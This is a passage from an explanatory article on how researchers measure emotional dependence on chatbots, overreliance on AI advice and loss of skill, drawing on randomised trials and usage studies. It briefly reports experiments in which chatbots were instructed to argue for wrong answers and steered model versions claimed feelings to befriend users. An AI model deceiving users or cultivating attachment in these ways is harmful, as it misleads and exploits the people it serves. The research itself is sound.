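Even a perfect reading of conversations would miss problems that users don't mention, such as sleeping badly, failing courses or avoiding friends. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person came back every night or what happened afterwards. They instructed the classifier to rely on what users explicitly said and did. This is sensible because guessing at hidden feelings would create more false positives, but it means the classifier can miss people who are dependent and don't say so.

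Of the three invented users, Marta, the role-player, is the clearest case of compulsive use. Under Anthropic's instructions, however, role-play is not evidence of dependency, so she would probably go uncounted unless she stepped out of the story and described her problem. Absorption in fictional worlds was the most common pattern among the self-described addicts on Reddit. The first screening removes purely technical conversations, so it would probably exclude Owen, who passes on a chatbot's calculations without checking them. Deniz is not dependent, but he is the most likely of the three to be flagged because he says warm things to his companion every evening.

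Changes in what people are willing to say can also look like changes in dependence. Sharma and colleagues found that the four factors, including attachment and reliance, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They could not tell whether users were worse off, had become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or were rating different kinds of conversations.

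### Privacy and the problem of checking

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so both companies limited who could see the conversations. Phang and colleagues had the classifiers produce only category labels for the ChatGPT conversations, and no person read the text. Anthropic's researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual conversations.

These protections are reasonable, but they make errors hard to find, because nobody can read a flagged conversation and see that the user was joking. They also help explain why Anthropic chose test conversations that users had rated with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Pressing either button shares the text with the company, so researchers can read those conversations, though they may not be typical.

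The labels are sensitive too. OpenAI and MIT linked theirs to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. A list of users whom a company considers emotionally dependent could harm those users if it leaked, or if the company used it to sell them something.

### Checking the labels with interviews

A company could get around much of this by asking a sample of users for permission to read their conversations and interview them. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews and for studies that follow people across conversations. The interviewers should be clinicians who don't know which users the classifier flagged. They would ask about sleep, work, friendships and failed attempts to cut down, and decide separately whether each person shows compulsive use, harmful attachment or neither. Overreliance would need a separate test of the person's skills.

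Interviewing flagged users would quickly show how many of them are affected. In the example with a million users, the company would find about 220 dependent people in 400 interviews, which is a precision of about 55%, give or take five percentage points. It could then estimate that about 1,200 of the 2,199 flagged users were dependent.

Finding the people the classifier missed is much harder. Only 300 of the 997,801 unflagged users are dependent, so if the company interviewed 2,000 of the unflagged users at random, it would probably find one dependent user or none. If it found none, the classifier could still have missed as many as 1,500, and the company could say only that between about 1,200 and 2,700 of its users were dependent.

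Researchers could narrow this range by interviewing more of the unflagged users who seem most likely to be affected, such as those whom the classifier almost flagged, who keep deleting and reinstalling the app, or who score high on a questionnaire. They would then weight the results to correct for oversampling these users. They would still need to interview some users chosen at random, because otherwise they would find only the kinds of dependence they already knew how to look for.

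Some people will refuse to take part, and those most ashamed of their use may be the most likely to refuse. Researchers can compare the share of people flagged among those who accept and those who decline, but this won't reveal differences that the classifier can't detect. The company would also have to repeat at least some of the interviews whenever it changed the classifier, the taxonomy or the chatbot, because any of these could alter the error rates.

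## Measuring overreliance and loss of skill by performance

Questionnaires miss people like Owen, the hypothetical analyst who passes on a chatbot's calculations without checking them. Researchers could instead give him an incorrect chatbot calculation and see whether he accepts it, or take the chatbot away and see how well he does the calculations alone.

Neither test asks people how dependent they feel, which is an advantage because self-reports are a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the two shared only 18% of their variation.

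### Following good advice and bad advice

Overreliance is following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. How often a person follows advice does not measure either one. Suppose Ana and Ben each do 100 tasks, each with two possible answers, using an AI that gets 80 of them right. Each of them follows the AI 80 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 75 | 60 |
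| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 5 | 20 |
| Total advice followed | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 5/20 = 25% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Underreliance | 5/80 = 6% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Correct final answers | 90 | 60 |

A usage log would show the same reliance for both, but Ana accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and Ben accepts all of them. Ana does better than the AI alone, while Ben would have done better by following it every time.

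The overreliance rates don't show how often the AI misled them, because people might have chosen the same wrong answers without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking people for an answer first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them change their minds. They ignore cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest:

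relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 100% on both. If Ana's first answer was already wrong on four of the five tasks where she followed wrong advice, the AI misled her only once. In that case, she started with 16 right answers on the tasks that the AI got wrong and kept 15 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 94%.

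### Whether people can tell the difference

Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI's advice came without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took to mean that people could recognise wrong advice. But people mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to its answer 30% of the time when it was right (the relative AI reliance) and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

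Comparing the two switching rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the same measures with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and its citations.

| Study and condition | Switched to right advice | Switched from a right answer after wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
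|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Hotel reviews, advice with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |
| Physicians, all decisions | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 |
| Physicians, a citation seemed to support the answer | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 |
| Physicians, no citation seemed to support it | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 |

The physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad, and the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The citations may not have caused this, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to think its citations supported it.

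An intervention can also appear to improve judgement when it only makes people follow the AI more often, because following an AI that is usually right improves the average result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of trials on which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overruled only about 40% of wrong advice with or without explanations.

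Researchers also define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to right advice counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported rate of overreliance unless they know which cases the researchers counted.

### Planting errors

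Measuring overreliance is slow when researchers have to wait for the AI to make mistakes. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions, but the physician was right and the AI wrong in only 48 of them. They estimated relative self-reliance at 64.6%, though with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

Researchers can get more of these cases by planting errors. One experiment, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who overrelied on the chatbot tended not to read the task carefully and to copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it. These signs could help researchers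 look for overreliance in ordinary use, but someone may copy a paragraph after checking it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed some chatbots to argue for the wrong answer every time. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, participants learned to distrust the consistently wrong chatbots, following them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the consistently right ones. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbots persuaded participants 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%.

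The experiments don't show that people will believe anything, because the questions were hard, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject a confident explanation. The researchers measured trust on the last question, which in two of the four experiments was the one each person had felt least sure about.

If participants find out that a test contains many planted errors, they become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use, and the test underestimates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. They gave no feedback during the main tasks, which probably limited suspicion, but a person who notices a few bad answers may still start checking the rest.

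Planted errors that researchers write themselves can also be easier to spot than a model's own, or harder if the researchers try to make them subtle. Real mistakes that the model made on similar tasks are better. Researchers could show each participant 20 tasks with one such mistake and vary which task contains it between participants. Each person would then see a realistic error rate of 5%, and the study would still collect one useful case per person. Researchers should tell participants about the mistakes afterwards so that nobody keeps believing them.

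### When the AI is rarely wrong

As models improve, their natural errors become too rare to study. Suppose that a model is wrong on 1% of tasks and that its users would get 70% of those right by themselves. Researchers would have to record about 6,900 decisions to find 48 in which the model was wrong and the user would have been right without it. They would instead have to plant errors or search for hard tasks, where users may be unable to judge any answer.

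Better models also change how much checking is sensible. If checking an answer takes two minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than once in 30 answers. If the model is wrong once in 200 answers, someone who never checks has an overreliance rate of 100% but may be using their time well. This reasoning doesn't apply when a missed error could kill a patient.

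The rate of overreliance can therefore rise while the harm falls. Suppose an old model is wrong on 20% of tasks and users accept a quarter of its errors, so they accept 50 errors per 1,000 tasks. If a new model is wrong on only 2% of tasks but users accept every error, they accept 20 per 1,000. A lab that reported only the overreliance rate would conclude that the problem had become four times worse. It should also report the model's error rate, the number of accepted errors and how serious they are, since the remaining errors could be the most harmful ones.

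### Taking the AI away

Researchers plant errors in AI output to test whether people accept them. To measure loss of skill, the other part of overreliance, they use a removal test, in which people work without AI after a period of using it.

The best-known example is the experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

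KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that the ChatGPT group solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than the group without AI but did only about as well on the test, so their practice results alone would have wrongly suggested a large gain in skill. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so their self-reports would have been misleading too.

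Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once in Python. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and the gap was biggest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

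Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it do everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more eager to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The AI group got 57% of the last three right, compared with 74% for the others.

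Part of that gap probably came from the analysis. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment tested everyone before giving anyone AI, and the gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations (71% against 77%). A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. All the tests came immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

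### Colonoscopy without AI

Studies of students and programmers learning something new can't show whether AI erodes existing skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days. In examinations done without AI, the share that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

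The study compared two periods, and more than the use of AI changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The detection rate with the AI switched on, 25.3%, was also lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

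A newer trial in Norway didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
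|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results were no better or worse after the AI was gone than before they had used it. The experienced doctors' slight decline could easily be chance. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss of skill, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study.

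The trials also tested different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, so they may have become less attentive on days without it while keeping their skill. The Norwegian doctors lost the AI altogether and had time to readjust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Given the Norwegian result as well, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is weak, but the claim is still worth testing.

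### What a drop means

A person may do badly without AI because they lost a skill, never gained it, or sensibly left the work to a tool they will still have. A single test after the AI is removed can't distinguish between these causes.

To show that someone lost a skill, researchers need to have measured it before AI was introduced. They also need a comparison group that went without AI, since skills and patients can change for other reasons. Of the studies above, only the two on colonoscopy measured an established professional skill before AI was introduced, and neither had a comparison group that went without it.

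The school and coding experiments are about skills that people never gained. The programmers, for example, had no knowledge of Trio to lose. This kind of harm is easy to overlook because the person never gets worse at anything. It may matter most for beginners, who could spend years producing good work with AI without learning to do it themselves.

The fraction experiments are harder to interpret. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI group probably missed some useful practice or stopped trying as hard. Liu and colleagues found that people who had used the AI to get answers skipped more problems afterwards. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so some may have decided that fractions weren't worth the effort without the AI. Paying for correct answers would help separate ability from effort.

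Whether a drop is harmful also depends on whether the person will need the skill. Few people would worry about an accountant who has become slow at long division, but one who can no longer tell when figures are implausible has a problem, because the calculator can't do that part of the job. Shen and Tamkin make a similar argument about programmers, who need to understand code in order to catch an AI's mistakes. A removal test should therefore include the tasks people still have to do when the AI is working, such as checking its output, and those they must do if it fails.

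The manager who never learned to code but tests the programs an AI writes would fail most removal tests without being harmfully dependent. Owen's case would be different if he could no longer spot errors he used to catch, because checking the figures is still his job.

### What a lab can test at each release

An AI company could run a planted-error test before every major release. It would randomly assign people to the old or new model, give both groups the same tasks with the same number of planted mistakes, and compare how many mistakes they accept. If each person sees one mistake, about 350 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%. The company should also report how often people reject right answers, because a model could reduce overreliance by making people distrust all its answers.

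A short removal test is also feasible, but it needs more people because the differences between two models are likely to be small. If they differ by 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect in the second fraction experiment, the company would need about 1,570 people per model. At the $3.40 per person that Liu and colleagues paid, participant payments would total about $11,000, which is trivial for a company releasing a major model. The test would show whether the new model leaves people less able or willing to work alone straight afterwards, but not whether years of use erode a skill.

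Finding that out takes months. Researchers would have to measure people's unaided skills, randomly assign some of the people to use AI in their normal work or studies, and periodically test everyone without AI. A final test after a few weeks of unaided practice would help show whether any lost skill comes back quickly. The company might have replaced the model by the time the results arrived, so it would learn more about a way of using AI than about a particular version of the model.

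Keeping the comparison group away from AI is difficult even for an hour. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of that group used AI anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite stricter instructions. The researchers had to move to another platform where they could record people's screens. In studies lasting several months, researchers could instead vary how much help the AI gives, for example by randomly giving some people hints and others full answers.

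Companies' usage data can't replace these studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning, while controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale. Exams and contests that ban AI can partly fill this gap because they test people without it after months or years of ordinary AI use.

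*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) applied this approach to records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 members of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete. Among people with no link to the elite contests that ban AI, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Among newer competitors who reached one of these contests, those whose records shifted more towards the same pattern did better there. The strongest programmers may have used AI to practise more effectively. But the contests admit only people who are already good, so this second comparison probably left out anyone whose skills had suffered badly.

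## Finding out whether AI use causes the harm

Even an accurate measure of harm doesn't show that AI caused it. Gallup's researchers couldn't tell why young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The chatbots may have made them lonely, lonely people may have turned to chatbots, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have led to both. All three can be true at once, and researchers can't separate them by surveying people only once.

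Following people over time helps a little. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. These findings fit both of the first two explanations. But someone whose relationship ended in March might start using a chatbot in April and be lonelier by June even if the chatbot didn't contribute.

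| Design | What it can rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | Chance, if the sample is large | All three explanations remain possible |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | That later loneliness caused earlier use | Events that affect both, people dropping out |
| Random assignment to a chatbot or an alternative | Differences that existed before the trial | People dropping out, participants' expectations |
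| Random encouragement to use a chatbot | The same differences | People ignoring the encouragement, or the encouragement affecting them in other ways |
| A sudden ban or outage | That users' loneliness caused the change in access | Other events at the same time, workarounds |

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a randomized trial, chance decides which group each person joins, so the groups should be similar at the start. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 981 people into nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

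The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose Turkish version fitted its proposed structure badly. In the revised version of their paper, they report that neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version drew a different main conclusion from the same trial, highlighting apparent benefits of voice over text.

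The trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because everyone in it used one. It also had too few people to reliably detect small differences between types of chatbot. With about 327 people using each type, a simple comparison of two types has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Phang and colleagues, who ran classifiers on chats from the same trial, linked the heaviest tenth of use to emotional dependence and less socialising. These are correlations, though a headline could easily present them as results of a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned only the chatbot and topic, and people decided for themselves how long to talk. Some may have talked longer because their month was going badly.

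### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

To find out whether a chatbot's personality causes attachment, researchers can vary the personality and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They created five versions of an open model using a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that made its replies warmer or colder by a chosen amount. The warmest version claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The team randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

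The researchers wanted to separate liking from wanting. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can crave something they no longer enjoy. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants to rate how engaging and likeable their chatbot was after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. By these self-reports, the warm chatbots caused more attachment.

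To check those reports, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. However, people said goodbye to the warm and cold versions at similar rates on average, and some may have done so out of politeness.

The team also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell, but this is not a count of people who were becoming dependent. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated.

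The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, which implies roughly 25% of the warm group and 21% of the cold group. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, one more person showed it for every 11.

Over four weeks of short conversations, the warm versions made people somewhat more attached but had no detectable effect on their well-being. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is a reason not to treat attachment as harm, though talking for several hours a day for a year could have a different effect.

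Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off. So a company that tested only a cold chatbot and an extremely warm one could miss the most habit-forming design. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderately warm version than to the warmest.

### Chatbots compared with something else

Other trials have compared chatbots with friends, games or ordinary life. Their results look contradictory until one checks what the comparison group was doing.

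Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either with the companion chatbot Replika or on word games. After 21 days, they found no overall difference in social health between the two groups. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their relationships, but the study did not randomize how humanlike it seemed to them.

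Shorter studies have found benefits. In experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot, and the researchers saw similar results when people talked to it daily for a week. But people who feel better right after a chat may feel no better a month later. Their mood can also improve because a person or a chatbot has asked about their day.

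UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal. If the trial had compared the chatbot only with texting another student, the chatbot might have looked harmful.

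The largest trial, in France, found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, by Osmonbekov (2026), gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that those in the first group generally found the conversations pleasant, so a company that asked only whether users enjoyed their chats would have missed the problem.

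| Trial | Randomised comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Text or voice, and different topics | No significant effects |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Five levels of warmth | More attachment, no detectable effect on well-being |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika or word games | No overall effect on social health |
| UBC Psychology, two weeks | Another student, a chatbot or a journal | Less loneliness only with another student |
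| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | More loneliness and depression |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks without AI |

The French trial and the experiment in which people gave up AI come closest to testing whether AI makes ordinary life worse, and both suggest that it can make people somewhat lonelier. But the French result might be due to dwelling on one's problems rather than to AI itself. Louis Fréget told Fortune that the conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. If so, writing a long diary entry about one's problems every day might do the same. A third group that kept such a diary would have helped to separate the two effects.

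### Encouraging people to use AI

The French trial used an encouragement design. Researchers can't force people to talk to a chatbot or stop the comparison group from doing so, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. They then compare everyone they encouraged, including people who ignored the request, with everyone they didn't. Comparing only those who complied would bring back selection bias, because people who stick to a daily routine for a month differ from those who give up.

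This comparison understates the effect on the people who changed their behaviour. Researchers can estimate that effect by dividing:

effect on those who changed = effect on the whole encouraged group / share who changed

Suppose encouragement raises the share of people who have daily AI conversations from 10% to 50%, and average loneliness rises by 0.04 standard deviations. The average effect on the people who started daily conversations because of the encouragement is 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.10 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if encouragement affects loneliness through the conversations alone. It would be wrong if the request itself made people think about how lonely they were.

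The calculation also needs an accurate record of who complied. Under the trial's pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), participants would record their own days of use and report the total at the end. Usage logs would be better, because people estimate their screen time badly.

### The economists' test of addiction

Loneliness is only one possible harm, and AI dependence requires difficulty cutting down as well as harm. Economists have studied that difficulty without asking people whether they feel addicted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as combining habit formation, where use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

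Their model represents habit as a stock, s, that builds up with use, x, and partly fades:

next period's habit = ρ × (s + x)

Here ρ is the share that carries over from one period to the next. The model represents self-control problems as temptation, γ. When planning ahead, a person values use at u(x), but when the time comes, they act as if it were worth u(x) + γx. The larger γ is, the more they exceed their plan. They expect their temptation to be γ̃, which may differ from γ. If γ̃ is above zero, they know they will be tempted and may want to restrict themselves, but they will still use more than they predict if γ̃ is below γ.

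To estimate these quantities, the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists randomised two treatments separately, so some people got both and some got neither.

The first treatment was a three-week payment of $2.50 for each hour by which people cut their use. During that time, they used the apps 56 minutes (39%) a day less than the comparison group. Even after the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the following three. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation.

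People knew about the payment three weeks before it started. They could have made the later reduction easier by weakening the habit early, but they cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day during those weeks. They predicted quite accurately that the payment would have lasting effects, yet mostly ignored this when deciding how much to use their phones.

The second treatment let people set daily time limits that most of them couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but they reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% kept limits tight enough to restrict their usual use until the end. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that they couldn't always stop when they wanted to.

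The researchers also asked people to predict their own use and rewarded accurate predictions. People in the comparison group used the apps about 6 minutes a day (4%) more than they predicted, even though the researchers had just told them how much they used the apps. This suggests people were slightly too optimistic about their self-control.

Combining these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because habits amplify any change. For each minute that people cut, they used the apps 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks (19/56) and 0.21 minutes less in the three weeks after that (12/56). If the effect keeps shrinking by the same factor (12/19, or 0.63), a permanent cut of one minute eventually becomes 1 + 0.34 / (1 − 0.63), or about 1.9 minutes. That turns 22 minutes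 into about 42, compared with 48 in the full model.

The 31% is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the economists report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

The figure also does not measure harm. The payment improved well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits had no clear effect on it. In this model, someone who watches YouTube for half an hour longer than planned has a self-control problem, even if they sleep and work normally. The participants were volunteers studied during the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

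### Using the economists' method on chatbots

Each part of this method could work for chatbots, but researchers have tried only some of them.

| Measure | How it would work for a chatbot | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary payment | Pay people to cut down for three weeks, then log their use for six more | Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop, but to study loneliness and social contact |
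| Temporary use | Ask people to use a chatbot, then see who continues | Guingrich and Graziano checked four weeks later |
| Demand for limits | Offer limits that users can't immediately override | Apparently no published chatbot trial |
| Forecasts | Reward people for predicting their use, then check the logs | Apparently no published chatbot trial |
| Price | Ask how much money people would want to give up AI for a week | Fréget and colleagues included this in their plan |

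Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group were still using Replika, while 62% of the other group were still playing word games. By this measure, Replika was less habit-forming than word games for people the researchers had picked at random. People who seek out a companion chatbot themselves may respond differently.

The price people put on AI is the weakest of these measures because it reflects usefulness as well as dependence. An accountant might demand $500 to give up AI in the last week of the tax year but not miss it on holiday. *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025) takes a related approach from behavioural economics, studying how rewarding people find chatbots relative to other things. This has the same weakness, since people may prefer a chatbot because it is better.

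Demand for limits is more informative, because it shows that people want to restrict their own future use. However, some people who need limits will decline them, and others will accept them for only a minor problem. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) found that about 25% of players used voluntary limits, far fewer than in the phone experiment. The difference may be due as much to how the researchers offered the limits as to how addictive the products were.

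Chatbot limits would have to cover every AI service a person uses, since people might otherwise switch to another. In the phone experiment, about half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps. Researchers should also separate work from personal use, since people may break a limit to finish urgent work.

Of the three invented users, Marta would be the easiest to detect. She would probably ask for a limit and still use the chatbot more than she predicted. Deniz has never wanted to cut down, so he would not want a limit. The method would not detect Owen's problem, which is that he doesn't check the chatbot's work.

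### When the chatbot disappears

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew it in early 2026.

Some users described the loss as a death. "I am in full grief mode today," wrote one person quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Others had practical complaints, such as a user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) who found the new model worse at reasoning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the movement by theme. About 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, including both practical help and companionship, and another 10% were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

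The posts are good evidence that some people were attached to GPT-4o. They don't show how many, because users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. They don't show compulsive use either, since people also grieve when a trusted therapist retires or a favourite café closes. It would help to know whether these users had tried to cut down before the change, and how they were doing months later. If their sleep and friendships improved after the loss, that would suggest the chatbot had been harming them.

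The withdrawal of GPT-4o wasn't a clean experiment either, because users could still talk to another model. Comparing paying customers, who got GPT-4o back, with everyone else wouldn't solve this, because the most attached users were probably the most willing to pay.

A service outage removes the chatbot at a time users didn't choose, so researchers can learn what people do without it. They could question users immediately, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without AI. Its questions covered stress and emotions, how people solved the task another way, and whether they noticed any benefits. The last two matter because someone who is annoyed for ten minutes and then finishes the job is not dependent in any worrying sense.

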